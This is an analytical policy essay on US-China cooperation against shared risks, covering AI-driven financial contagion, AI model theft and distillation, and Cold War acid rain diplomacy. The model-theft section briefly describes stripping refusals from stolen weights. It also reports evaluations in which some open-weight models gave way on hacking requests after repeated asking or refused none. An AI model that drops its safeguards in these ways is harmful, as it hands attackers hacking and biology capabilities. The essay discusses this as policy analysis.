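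American allies seem to have been more exposed than China to the fall in AI shares. On November 25, the day after the Nasdaq fell 1.5%, South Korea's main index lost 6.2% and Taiwan's lost 5%, while Shanghai lost 1.5% and Hong Kong 0.3% (Lai 2026, *Asian stocks mostly decline as AI shares tumble after a retreat*). South Korea and Taiwan make many of the chips that American AI companies buy. India's market rose 2.4% that day, and many American shares outside the AI industry had risen the day before, so investors were leaving the AI industry rather than the stock market as a whole.

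### What ties the two economies together

China's economy depends more on selling to America than America's does on selling to China. In 2024 Americans bought about $440 billion of Chinese goods, roughly 2.3% of China's output, while China bought about $145 billion of American goods, 0.5% of America's output. Tariffs reduced trade between the two countries from about $580 billion to a little over $400 billion in 2025, and Lai reports that the Trump administration is expected to raise tariffs again. But China still had a record trade surplus of nearly $1.2 trillion with the world last year. It would therefore suffer from an American crisis that spread to its other customers, even if it sold nothing to the United States.

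China also lends to the American government. Its holdings of Treasury bonds peaked at about $1.3 trillion in 2013 and had fallen below $700 billion by late 2025, though it may hold more through banks in other countries. If a crisis cut the value of those bonds by 10%, China would lose about $70 billion, compared with about $130 billion if the same fall had happened in 2013.

China's capital controls limit how quickly money can enter or leave. Chinese citizens can normally exchange only $50,000 a year into foreign currency, and foreigners own a few percent of mainland shares. A panic among American investors therefore has little direct effect in Shanghai. Prices can still fall for other reasons, as in 2008, when the Shanghai index lost about 65% even though controls were tighter than they are now.

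China's capital controls do not stop its financial shocks from spreading abroad either. In August 2015, after Chinese shares had been falling for two months, China's central bank unexpectedly lowered the value of the yuan by almost 2%. On August 24 the Shanghai index fell 8.5%. The American S&P 500 fell 3.9% the same day, and the Dow Jones dropped more than 1,000 points within minutes of opening. American exchanges halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds because prices were moving too fast.

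The shock spread because investors concluded that China's economy was weaker than they had thought and sold shares in companies that depended on it. Americans owned too few Chinese shares for direct losses to explain the fall in American share prices. In September the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, put off raising interest rates, citing developments abroad. But the S&P 500 had recovered most of its losses by November, and the American economy kept growing. So a shock can spread from China to the United States despite China's capital controls, though this one harmed share prices more than jobs.

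### 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, foreign banks borrowed dollars to buy American assets, including bonds based on mortgages that many homeowners could not repay. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lenders stopped renewing the banks' dollar loans. A European bank that needed dollars could not get them from its own central bank, which can create euros but not dollars.

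The Federal Reserve responded by lending dollars to other central banks in exchange for their currencies, an arrangement called a swap line. The foreign central bank lent the dollars to its own banks and took the risk that they would not repay. The Federal Reserve eventually opened lines to 14 central banks, and the amount outstanding peaked at about $580 billion in December 2008. Most of the money went to allies such as the European Central Bank, Japan and Britain, but Brazil, Mexico, South Korea and Singapore also received lines of $30 billion each.

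China, Russia and India received no swap lines from the Federal Reserve. China hardly needed one, since it had about $1.9 trillion in foreign reserves. Russia had about $600 billion in August 2008 and spent about a third of that over the following months, mostly to support the ruble as the price of oil collapsed. The swap lines went to friends and useful partners, and American officials had little reason to think they needed to include Russia to protect American banks.

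The harm was also uneven. In 2009 the American economy shrank by about 2.5% and the Russian economy by 7.8%, while China's grew by about 9% even though its exports fell by 16%. If the Chinese government had judged only by relative gains, it could have regarded the crisis as a success.

China nevertheless helped to end the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2008 it announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, or about $586 billion. A week later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia, met for the first time and promised to support growth. In April 2009 they agreed on $1.1 trillion of support for the world economy, much of it through the IMF. They also set up the Financial Stability Board, whose members included China and Russia. Neither had belonged to the body it replaced.

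About 20 million Chinese migrant workers had lost their jobs, according to a Chinese official, so the government would probably have spent heavily without any summit. The stimulus is therefore weak evidence that rivals cooperate when a danger is large enough. It looks like the case in the model where each state acts alone because the benefit at home exceeds the cost. The G20's promise not to restrict trade was a better test, because each government could gain by breaking it. The World Bank found that 17 of the 20 members had introduced measures that restricted trade within four months.

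### A reported plan to sell American bonds

In his 2010 memoir, *On the Brink*, Henry Paulson, the US Treasury secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, described a Russian attempt to make the crisis worse. He wrote that he learned during the Beijing Olympics that August that Russian officials had made a high-level approach to China. They had suggested that the two countries sell large amounts of bonds issued by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the companies that supported much of the American mortgage market. The sale would have forced the US government to rescue the companies. By Paulson's account, China declined.

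Russian officials denied the story when the memoir came out. Paulson repeated it to the BBC in 2014 and attributed it to a senior person he would not name. The story is plausible, since Russia was at war with Georgia, an American partner, that same month. But no document has confirmed it, so it rests on Paulson's secondhand account.

If the account is right, it is a rare test of whether exposure makes a rival careful. American government surveys show that China held about $527 billion of long-term bonds from the mortgage agencies in June 2008. Russia held far fewer and had been selling them. If a joint sale had cut the value of all such bonds by 10%, China would have lost about $50 billion, and American holders perhaps $350 billion. If China also counted half the gap between those losses as a benefit, as in the earlier example of relative gains, it would have seen a net gain of $100 billion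 and had reason to sell.

China's refusal suggests that it cared less than that about relative gains, or that it expected further losses. Americans were buying about $340 billion of Chinese goods a year, and a deeper crisis would have cut those purchases and the value of China's other American investments. Refusing to join an attack did not amount to helping, though. Over the next year China protected itself without starting a panic, by reducing its long-term agency holdings to about $454 billion and buying more of the safer Treasury bonds.

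The same bonds gave China both a stake in American stability and some leverage over the US. In September 2008 the US government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, protecting the holders of their bonds. China got the rescue that the reported plan had aimed at without having to threaten anyone, because American officials knew how much it owned and took its worries seriously. China now holds fewer Treasury bonds, so a threat to sell them would be weaker, but China would also lose less by carrying it out.

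### Rating the harm

| Test | Crisis that AI starts or speeds up | Fall in AI share prices |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | High. Trade, prices and dollar debts carry it abroad, and capital controls only weaken it. | Moderate. It hit South Korea and Taiwan harder than mainland China. |
| Symmetry | Moderate to low. Both sides lose, but in 2008 some lost far more than others. | Moderate. Both countries have AI companies that need investors' money. |
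| Control | Low once a panic begins. Higher beforehand, because a state can sell bonds or time an attack. | Low. Nobody can aim a market crash precisely, though export limits can hurt a rival's companies. |
| Dependence | Moderate. Each country can strengthen its own banks, but much of the world relies on the Federal Reserve for dollars. | Low, unless banks hold a lot of the debt. |
| Cost of the remedy | Low for lending against good collateral, high for revealing which banks are weak. | Low. Each government can limit its own banks' lending to AI companies. |

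Financial contagion therefore gives the United States and China a limited shared interest, which is strongest after a crisis has begun. If AI made panics run in hours, rescue arrangements would have to exist before the crisis. The Federal Reserve has had permanent swap lines with five central banks since 2013, but not with China's. In 2020 it also began lending dollars to approved foreign central banks that put up Treasury bonds as security. These loans require little trust, because the Fed can keep the bonds if it isn't repaid, and they give a rival in trouble a reason not to sell its bonds.

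Information is harder to share. The National (2026) reported that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that the risks of advanced AI "will not respect national borders". The FSB has since published 12 voluntary sound practices for financial firms that use AI. Regulators would learn more if they told each other which banks had been attacked and which suppliers had failed, but those details could help attackers, as could lists of lax DNA suppliers.

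## Who is harmed when an AI model is stolen

When one government steals an AI model from another, the thief gains the model's capabilities and the victim loses part of its lead, but no one else is necessarily harmed. If a criminal group obtains the model, or someone posts a stolen copy on a public website, both governments face a danger.

The model of two states and one precaution covers both cases. Suppose better security at American laboratories is worth 6 to the United States. If it keeps out criminals who would have attacked both American and Chinese banks, it might spare China harm worth 2, a spillover share of one third. If it keeps out Chinese spies who would have taken home something worth 3, China loses 3 and the share is −0.5. An agreement helps only when the security costs more than *b*, its value to the United States, but less than *b*(1 + *s*), where *s* is the spillover share.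 No cost meets both conditions when *s* is negative.

Effective security at American laboratories would stop both China and criminals from stealing models. In this example, it would spare China 2 units of harm from criminals but deny it 3 units of benefit from its own theft. China would therefore prefer the laboratories to remain poorly secured, even though it would still suffer the harm from criminals.

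### Theft of weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge, train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and search it for weaknesses that the original shares. The largest models are roughly 2,500 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Running a model that size would take about 14 AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. A government could get those easily, but most criminals would have to rent them from a company that might notice, so the most advanced weights are worth more to a state than to most criminals.

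In 2024, Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND counted 38 distinct ways to steal a model's weights, including bribing employees and breaking into the developer's suppliers. No state is publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading model. The closest American prosecution is of a former Google engineer, whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 for taking AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The trade secrets described the chips and software that Google uses to train models.

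Model weights have already leaked to the public. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights on the message board 4chan. No disaster followed, and Meta released the next version openly that July. The episode shows how quickly weights can leak, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm a leak would do now, because LLaMA was far less capable than today's models.

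Unauthorized use of a model on its developer's own servers is less serious than theft, because the developer can close an account but cannot recall a stolen file. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that outsiders had gained access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills that the company offered only to selected users, according to Security Management.

### Distillation

A company that distills a strong model sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. It may also ask for the reasoning behind each answer, because a model learns more from worked steps than from results alone, or have the strong model grade the weaker one's attempts. The copy is partial, since the new model mostly learns what the company thought to ask about.

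In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 150,000, or less than 1% of the total.

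Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic traced the campaigns partly through request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

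OpenAI similarly complained to a House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. The White House followed in April with a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Kratsios also argued that abilities copied this way may not last as companies get better at detecting the copying, Axios reported.

On September 8, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, issued a joint advisory on distillation (2026). It called distillation the core of the development strategy at DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice.

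The agencies' dates do not fully match their list of source models. They date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models from late 2024 to mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before most of the listed models existed. Later versions of R1 and V3 could explain some of the mismatch.

The agencies also accuse Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 came out in early June 2026, and Moonshot had announced that it would release K3's weights at the end of July. The copied answers were therefore available for only about seven weeks and probably affected only the last stages of K3's training. This makes the claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI harder to accept without more evidence. It doesn't show that the accusations are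 false, and three American sources agree on the general pattern.

### China's reply

The next day, China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless and without legal basis. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but offered to discuss the matter on equal terms. The foreign ministry dismissed the charges as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

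The two sides agree that distillation is legitimate. Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the American agencies accept it as a research technique. They object to fake accounts, evaded blocks and broken terms of service, which the commerce ministry's statement did not address. China's point about the law has some merit, however, because breaking a company's terms of service is a breach of contract, which is different from breaking into its computers and taking a file.

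Chinese scholars also see a commercial motive. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets the April memo as an effort to keep access to advanced AI in line with American interests. Anthropic does have a commercial interest, since it competes with the companies it accused. It also supports restrictions on selling them advanced chips and argues that distillation undermines those restrictions.

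The dispute has produced cooperation on only one side. The American agencies recommend that companies share intelligence about distillers with each other, the US government and allied nations. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the copied models perform worse. These are sensible ways to hinder a competitor, but they give China no reason to help.

Anthropic argues that copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the originals, and that the danger multiplies if the copier publishes the weights. All six accused companies have released open-weight models. If Anthropic is right about the safeguards, distillation that initially benefits one rival can eventually endanger both.

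### What theft adds when open models are close behind

The value of a stolen model depends on what the thief could already use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) matches each major open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

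In hacking, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models is about twice as wide. The research group Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October, based on its index of cyber ability (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

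AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests, so comparing their estimates cannot show whether the gap has widened since the summer.

Judging by these figures, a Chinese company that stole the best released American model would move ahead by roughly three months in general ability and six or seven months in hacking. The advantage would shrink as the victim released newer models. Six months could still matter a great deal to a government that might want the hacking ability during a crisis.

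Theft may be worth more than this. American companies have stronger models they have not released, and Raschka points out that some of these may have reached a given score long before public models did. The tests may also overstate how capable open models are. When Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks.

If the American accusations are broadly right, Chinese models are only three months behind partly because their developers have been training them on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. The narrow gap would then show that stealing weights adds little on top of distillation, but not that copying in general adds little.

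### Whether open release is as dangerous as a leak

An openly released model file and a leaked one are much the same to anyone who wants to misuse the model. AISI describes the risk as persistent and irreversible, because users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused hacking tasks but complied after testers asked again a few times. GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks in another evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

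Open models are also cheap to misuse. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that its researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

If open models can already do this, a leak might add little. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that keeping one powerful model away from attackers no longer made much difference. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, defended a similar view. Lambert had written that releasing Mythos as an open-weight model in April would have been "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Others had been much more alarmed. Lambert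 quotes the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who warned that it would be an "actual disaster" if criminals or hostile state hackers got the model.

Lambert's evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and little had changed in the month after its release. But GLM-5.3 is five points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index, so its release only partly tests the prediction of a quick catastrophe. By late October, a wave of serious software flaws had also made Lambert nervous about the original claim. The prediction has done badly so far, but a few weeks is a short time to judge it.

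A leak differs from an open release mainly in timing. AISI calls the gap between closed and open models a preparation period, in which defenders can use the strongest models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. If criminals stole the best hacking model on the day of its release, defenders would lose most of that six- or seven-month period.

A company that plans to publish a model can test it first or leave dangerous material out of its training. Defenders, researchers and small businesses can then use it openly. A leaked model helps defenders less, because a hospital or bank is unlikely to run stolen software, but a criminal would. According to AISI, open models also let organizations keep their data private and allow safety research that needs access to the weights.

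Governments have different reasons to care about model theft and open release. No government wants a company to lose control of its best model to criminals, but many people in both the US and China support open release. ABC News describes China as wanting its open, cheaper models to be used widely around the world, and reports that US Treasury Secretary Bessent wants more American ones to counter them. Asking China to stop publishing weights would mean asking it to give up influence, even if the danger is similar to that of a leak.

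An openly released model can help a rival as directly as a stolen one. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on one of Meta's Llama models, which they could get without spying.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On September 25, 2015, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and Barack Obama announced that neither the Chinese nor the US government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to help with each other's cybercrime investigations and to set up a hotline.

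The promise covered only commercial theft. Both countries still considered spying on governments acceptable. That summer, American officials had disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken the personal records of about 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office.

The two governments made this promise without facing a common danger, since Chinese companies were gaining designs and business plans stolen from American ones. Washington gave up little by agreeing, because it said it already did not steal secrets for American companies. China's reason to agree was pressure from the Obama administration. American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking in 2014, and in April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions for cyberattacks. Weeks before Xi's visit, the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing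 sanctions against Chinese companies.

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported on 72 groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. Their successful intrusions had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than five in May 2016. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot be the whole cause.

There are three main explanations, and each fits part of the evidence:

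| Explanation | Evidence for it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of sanctions | The fall was steepest in the summer before the summit. | It began before Obama signed the sanctions order, though after the 2014 charges. |
| Chinese military reform | Xi was tightening control of the armed forces, and at the end of 2015 he merged their hacking units into a new force. | It does not explain why China made a public promise. |
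| Better hiding | Some groups stayed active, and hacking later moved towards China's civilian intelligence service. | It is hard to test, since FireEye could count only what it detected. |

The explanations are compatible. A leader who wanted to stop soldiers from hacking for private profit could have given up some careless theft, received credit from Washington for that, and kept the most valuable operations. American security companies disagreed about how much had changed. CrowdStrike reported that China-linked hackers tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the first three weeks after the promise, including one the day after it was made.

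The G20 countries endorsed the same rule in November 2015, and China made similar promises to Britain, Canada and Australia. In November 2017, however, American prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security company with hacking into companies including Siemens. A year later Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two more men, whom they linked to Chinese state security, with stealing from companies around the world. China denied the accusations.

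By then the United States had begun a trade war. If the fear of sanctions had been holding hackers back, tariffs that came anyway would have weakened that fear. If stealing is worth 3 to a government and sanctions would do it 4 units of harm, it will hold back only if it thinks stealing raises the chance of sanctions by more than 75 percentage points. Once it expects the same punishment whether or not it steals, stealing doesn't raise that chance at all. This explanation fits the timing, although China's hackers might have needed those years to reorganize anyway.

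The 2015 promise would not clearly cover distillation either. The governments promised not to commit theft or knowingly support it, but the American agencies allege only that the Chinese government was probably aware of what private companies were doing. A new promise would have to define which kinds of copying count as theft, and the two governments disagree about that.

### Rating the harm

The right-hand column covers criminals and terrorists who steal a model themselves, and copies that leak after a state or company has taken them.

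| Test | Theft by a rival | Leak to third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Low. The thief has to take the model, and any harm depends on how it uses it. | High. Copies can travel anywhere, though somebody still has to misuse them. |
| Symmetry | Very low. The thief gains what the victim loses. | Moderate. Both countries face criminals, but not always the same ones. |
| Control | High. The thief can keep the copy to itself and aim its use. | Very low once copies are public. |
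| Dependence | Low. The victim needs better security, and the thief doesn't depend on it. | Moderate. A careless laboratory in either country could endanger both, but less so as open models catch up. |
| Cost of the remedy | Very high for the thief, which would give up a cheap source of ability. | Low for security at home, high for revealing its weak points. |

Leaks to third parties therefore give the United States and China a shared interest in preventing them, but a weaker one than a contagious virus does, and open-weight models weaken it further. Each government already has a strong reason to protect its best models because it fears the other. An American laboratory that hires more guards to keep out Chinese spies also keeps out criminals who might have used a stolen model to attack Shanghai, which protects China without China having to ask.

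Rival governments would find it harder to warn each other of a theft. If a model's weights were stolen from an American laboratory, the US government would suspect China first and hesitate to tell Beijing what was taken and how the thief got in. If the thief was a criminal group, Chinese banks would lose the time they needed to prepare.

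## Acid rain in Cold War Europe

In 1979, countries from both Cold War blocs signed a treaty on air pollution. They monitored the pollution together, and in 1985 many of them promised to cut their sulphur emissions by 30%. Economists have since tried to estimate how much of the later drop in pollution these agreements caused, which makes acid rain one of the best tests of whether a common danger changes how rivals behave.

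### Where the sulphur went

When a power station burns coal or oil, the sulphur in the fuel leaves the chimney as sulphur dioxide, a gas that can stay in the air for up to a week. Some of it turns into sulphuric acid and falls in rain, and some settles on the ground dry. The acid kills fish, wears away stone and can damage forests. Power companies had built tall chimneys to clear the air of nearby towns, and these sent the sulphur further.

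In 1967 a Swedish soil scientist, Svante Odén, blamed the growing acidity of Scandinavian lakes on smoke from Britain and Central Europe. Scandinavia's winds blow mostly from the west and south-west, and its thin soils do little to neutralize acid. A 1970s study by the OECD, a group of mostly Western industrial countries, confirmed that emissions in one European country measurably affected the air and rain in others.

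*Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004), a UN history written by people who worked on the treaty, includes the monitoring network's estimates for 2000. Emissions had fallen a long way by then, but wind patterns were the same. The table gives the main sources of the sulphur that landed on six countries. The rest came from other countries, ships and natural sources.

| Where the sulphur fell | Share from the country itself | Largest foreign source |
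|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5% | Britain, 18% |
| Sweden | 7% | Poland, 18% |
| Finland | 11% | Russia, 17% |
| Germany | 47% | France, 10% |
| Poland | 58% | Germany, 7% |
| Britain | 68% | Spain, 4% |

Britain sent Norway about 13,300 tonnes of sulphur that year, while Norway sent Britain too little to register in the estimates. But 131,000 tonnes of British sulphur fell on Britain itself, so a British cut spared Norway only a tenth as much sulphur as it spared Britain. Nearly half of Britain's sulphur fell into the North Sea and the Atlantic. The spillover share compares benefits, not tonnes, so it could still have reached one third if each tonne did just over three times as much damage in Norway as in Britain, which is quite possible given Norway's soils.

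### A subject for a conference

The treaty began with Soviet diplomacy. In the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, 35 states, including members of both blocs and countries in neither, accepted Europe's postwar borders and promised to cooperate on security, trade and the environment. The Soviet Union soon proposed high-level European conferences on the environment, transport and energy. Several Western governments, angry about Soviet human rights violations, dismissed the idea as propaganda.

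Valentin Sokolovsky, a senior Soviet negotiator, recalls in the UN history that Soviet experts then searched earlier UN and Helsinki documents for a promising subject and settled on acid rain. They calculated that several times as much acid rain blew into the European part of the Soviet Union as blew out of it to the west, and they estimated the damage to Soviet farming at more than $150 million a year.

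The Soviet Union thus had a real interest as a downwind country, but Moscow had wanted a conference before it chose the topic. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish negotiator, doubts that strong environmental views motivated the proposal, or that most of the governments that accepted it had urgent environmental aims. He thinks both sides needed a way to keep talking as détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, began to fail, and that pollution could hardly upset the military balance. Sokolovsky had more reason than Björkbom to present Soviet motives favorably, yet the order of events in his own account supports Björkbom.

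In 1978 Gro Harlem Brundtland, Norway's environment minister, visited the Soviet Union. The two governments agreed that Norway would present the plan, because Western governments would resist any proposal from Moscow. Norway was to win over the other Nordic countries, and the Soviet Union was to win over its own allies.

Britain, France and West Germany opposed firm limits on sulphur emissions, as did East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, which burned a great deal of coal. The British delegation questioned whether acid rain crossed borders at all, until Norway and Sweden showed that far more sulphur fell on them than they emitted. Countries' positions on cuts depended much more on how much coal they burned and which way the wind blew than on their alliances.

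In November 1979, 34 governments and the European Economic Community signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva. The treaty only required them to "endeavour to limit" air pollution and reduce it as far as possible. The Nordic countries had wanted specific cuts, but most Western governments refused, partly because they did not believe the Eastern bloc would carry them out. Six weeks later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, ending détente. The Soviet Union was still the first to ratify the treaty, in May 1980.

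### What each side would show the other

The monitoring network, EMEP, had already started in 1977. According to the historian Rothschild (2016), it was the first concrete collaboration between the blocs after the Helsinki agreement, and worries about sharing data with the enemy influenced how it worked.

EMEP combined governments' estimates of how much sulphur their countries emitted with measurements of sulphur in the air and rain, many of them taken in remote places. Computer models then followed masses of air across Europe and calculated how much sulphur each one picked up, how much of it changed chemically on the way and where it came down. EMEP used these calculations to produce a table, like the one above, showing which countries' sulphur had fallen where.

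The models worked best if each government reported its emissions square by square on a map. The Soviet Union refused, because such a map would have revealed where its industry was. Instead, it offered its national total and a calculation of how much sulphur crossed each 150-kilometer stretch of its western border. Soviet scientists already had a suitable model, which they had tested on fallout from nuclear weapons tests. American, Norwegian and Soviet experts met in Oslo and agreed that its results could be compared with those of the Western model.

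Norway ran the Western calculations, and a center in Moscow ran the Eastern ones, which included the Soviet Union's allies until 1991. The Norwegian modelers could therefore calculate how much Soviet sulphur reached Finland or Sweden without knowing which factories emitted it. The United States also withheld its own detailed map. Western experts had difficulty getting permission to visit some measuring stations in the Eastern bloc.

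The weakness of this arrangement was that Moscow both supplied the data and did the calculations. Stations in neighboring countries gave a rough check. If they had recorded far more sulphur on easterly winds than Moscow's figures implied, either the figures or the model would have been wrong, but nobody could have told which. Di Primio (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime*, concluded that EMEP's data were necessary but not sufficient for checking that countries kept their promises. EMEP's centers were national laboratories, and it could not independently inspect any country's emissions.

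EMEP could work with such weak checks because the stakes were low. The Soviet government would have gained no military advantage over its neighbors by understating its sulphur emissions, and those neighbors could still measure the sulphur that fell on their territory.

### Thirty percent

In June 1983, at the first meeting of the treaty's governing body, Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed that every country cut its sulphur emissions by 30% from their 1980 level by 1993. West Germany, an important opponent of the original treaty, was by then in favor. Its newspapers had been reporting that acid rain was killing the country's forests, and the Green movement had become a political force. The mass death of forests that many Germans feared never happened, but the fear was enough to change West Germany's position.

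The 30% figure had little basis in science. Dieter Jost, a West German negotiator, remembers officials doing a simple sum one afternoon and evening in Munich in 1984. Equipment for cleaning chimney gases removed 80% to 95% of the sulphur, so fitting it to all power stations would cut most countries' emissions by about 30%. A single number was easy to negotiate and check, but it did not account for how much damage each country's sulphur did or what it would cost to remove.

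In July 1985, 21 countries signed the Helsinki Protocol, which added the 30% cut to the treaty and made it binding on those that ratified the protocol. A country could comply by cutting either its total sulphur emissions or the amount that crossed its borders.

The choice suited the Soviet Union, which could keep the locations of its industry secret because its own scientists calculated how much sulphur crossed the border. It could also concentrate on plants in the west of the country and leave those beyond the Urals alone, since their smoke rarely reached Europe. This did little harm to its neighbors, because only the sulphur that crossed the border affected them.

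The promise also required almost no extra effort, because the Soviet Union would have made the cut without a treaty. It had found chimney-cleaning equipment too expensive, but it was already replacing coal and oil with natural gas. Sokolovsky says existing plans would have cut emissions in its European territory by at least 43% between 1980 and 1993.

Björkbom suspects that Moscow also hoped to divide NATO by appealing to West German voters. The Soviet bloc had at first opposed the Nordic proposal, but it softened its position just as the United States was preparing to station new nuclear missiles in West Germany. Many of the voters who worried about the forests also strongly opposed the missiles. When the Americans and British attacked the proposal, Sokolovsky, who was chairing the meeting, paused it to consult his allies, and nearly all of them avoided committing to a position. Björkbom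 is guessing at private intentions, but the guess fits well with Sokolovsky's explanation, because a promise that requires no sacrifice is a convenient way to please foreign voters.

### Who refused

Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign the protocol to cut sulphur emissions by 30%, though all three sent a good deal of their sulphur to other countries. Poland depended heavily on coal. Britain and the United States argued that nobody had justified the 30% figure scientifically, and Björkbom concedes the point.

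The American refusal disappointed Canada, a close ally. American smoke was damaging Canadian lakes, and Canada had hosted the March 1984 meeting at which ten countries formed a "30% Club", partly in the hope that the United States would join. The United States instead carried out a ten-year research program and passed its own law in 1990, with a target of 40% below 1980 emissions. The Soviet Union, NATO's main enemy, had accepted a limit five years before the United States did. The cost of cutting emissions for each government explains this better than alliances do.

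### Did the promise change anything?

By 1993 every country bound by the protocol had cut its sulphur emissions by at least 30%, and their combined emissions had fallen by more than half. But Britain, which had refused to join, had also cut its emissions by about a third. The protocol deserves credit only for cuts that its members would not have made without it.

*A Tale of Two Collectives* (Murdoch, Sandler and Sargent, 1997) modeled how each of 25 European countries decided how much to spend on cleaner air, given its income, the share of its sulphur that fell at home and the relief it got from its neighbors' cuts. It counted all cuts up to 1985 as voluntary, and after that only cuts beyond 30%. In Murdoch and Sandler's 1994 draft of the paper, which covered 26 countries, those that got more relief from their neighbors cut less themselves. Richer and politically freer countries cut more.

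The draft also shows that Austria, Denmark, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden had already cut their emissions by more than 30% by 1985, the year of the protocol. Belgium, Finland, Norway, Switzerland and West Germany did so soon afterwards. Countries that ratified exceeded the target by more than those that did not, but this could be because ratifying spurred them to cut more or because the countries keenest to cut were the ones that ratified.

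A larger spillover helps rivals cooperate only if the benefit each country gets at home from cutting pollution does not shrink at the same time. Nitrogen oxides, which come mostly from vehicles, also cause acid rain and generally travel further than sulphur, but the agreement on them was much weaker. A 1988 protocol asked countries only to return to their 1987 emissions by the end of 1994. Part of the reason is that a government can control a few hundred power stations more easily than millions of cars. Another is that a country that exports more of its pollution gains less at home from cutting it.

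Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, tried to account for countries choosing whether to ratify. They found large emissions cuts among countries that ratified, but no discernible effect of the protocol itself.

Later estimates of the protocol's effect depend heavily on the method. *Do Collective Actions Clear Common Air?* (Aakvik and Tjøtta 2007) compared 30 European countries between 1960 and 2002 and estimated that the protocol reduced emissions by about 3% a year, which would come to roughly 22% over eight years. The version published in 2011 controlled for a separate long-term trend in each country and found no significant effect.

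Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, argued that such trends absorb the effect researchers are looking for. Isaksen instead compared each ratifying country with a "synthetic" twin, a weighted mix of non-ratifying countries whose combined emissions had followed a similar path in the 1970s. Five years after 1980 the ratifying countries emitted 23% less than their twins, and after ten years 22% less.

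This is the best evidence that the agreements mattered, but the whole gap opened between 1980 and 1985, before the protocol bound any country. When Isaksen measured from 1987, the year the protocol came into force, the effect was small and statistically insignificant. Isaksen argues that governments began cutting early because of the 1979 treaty. That is plausible for the Nordic countries, which had pressed for cuts from the start.

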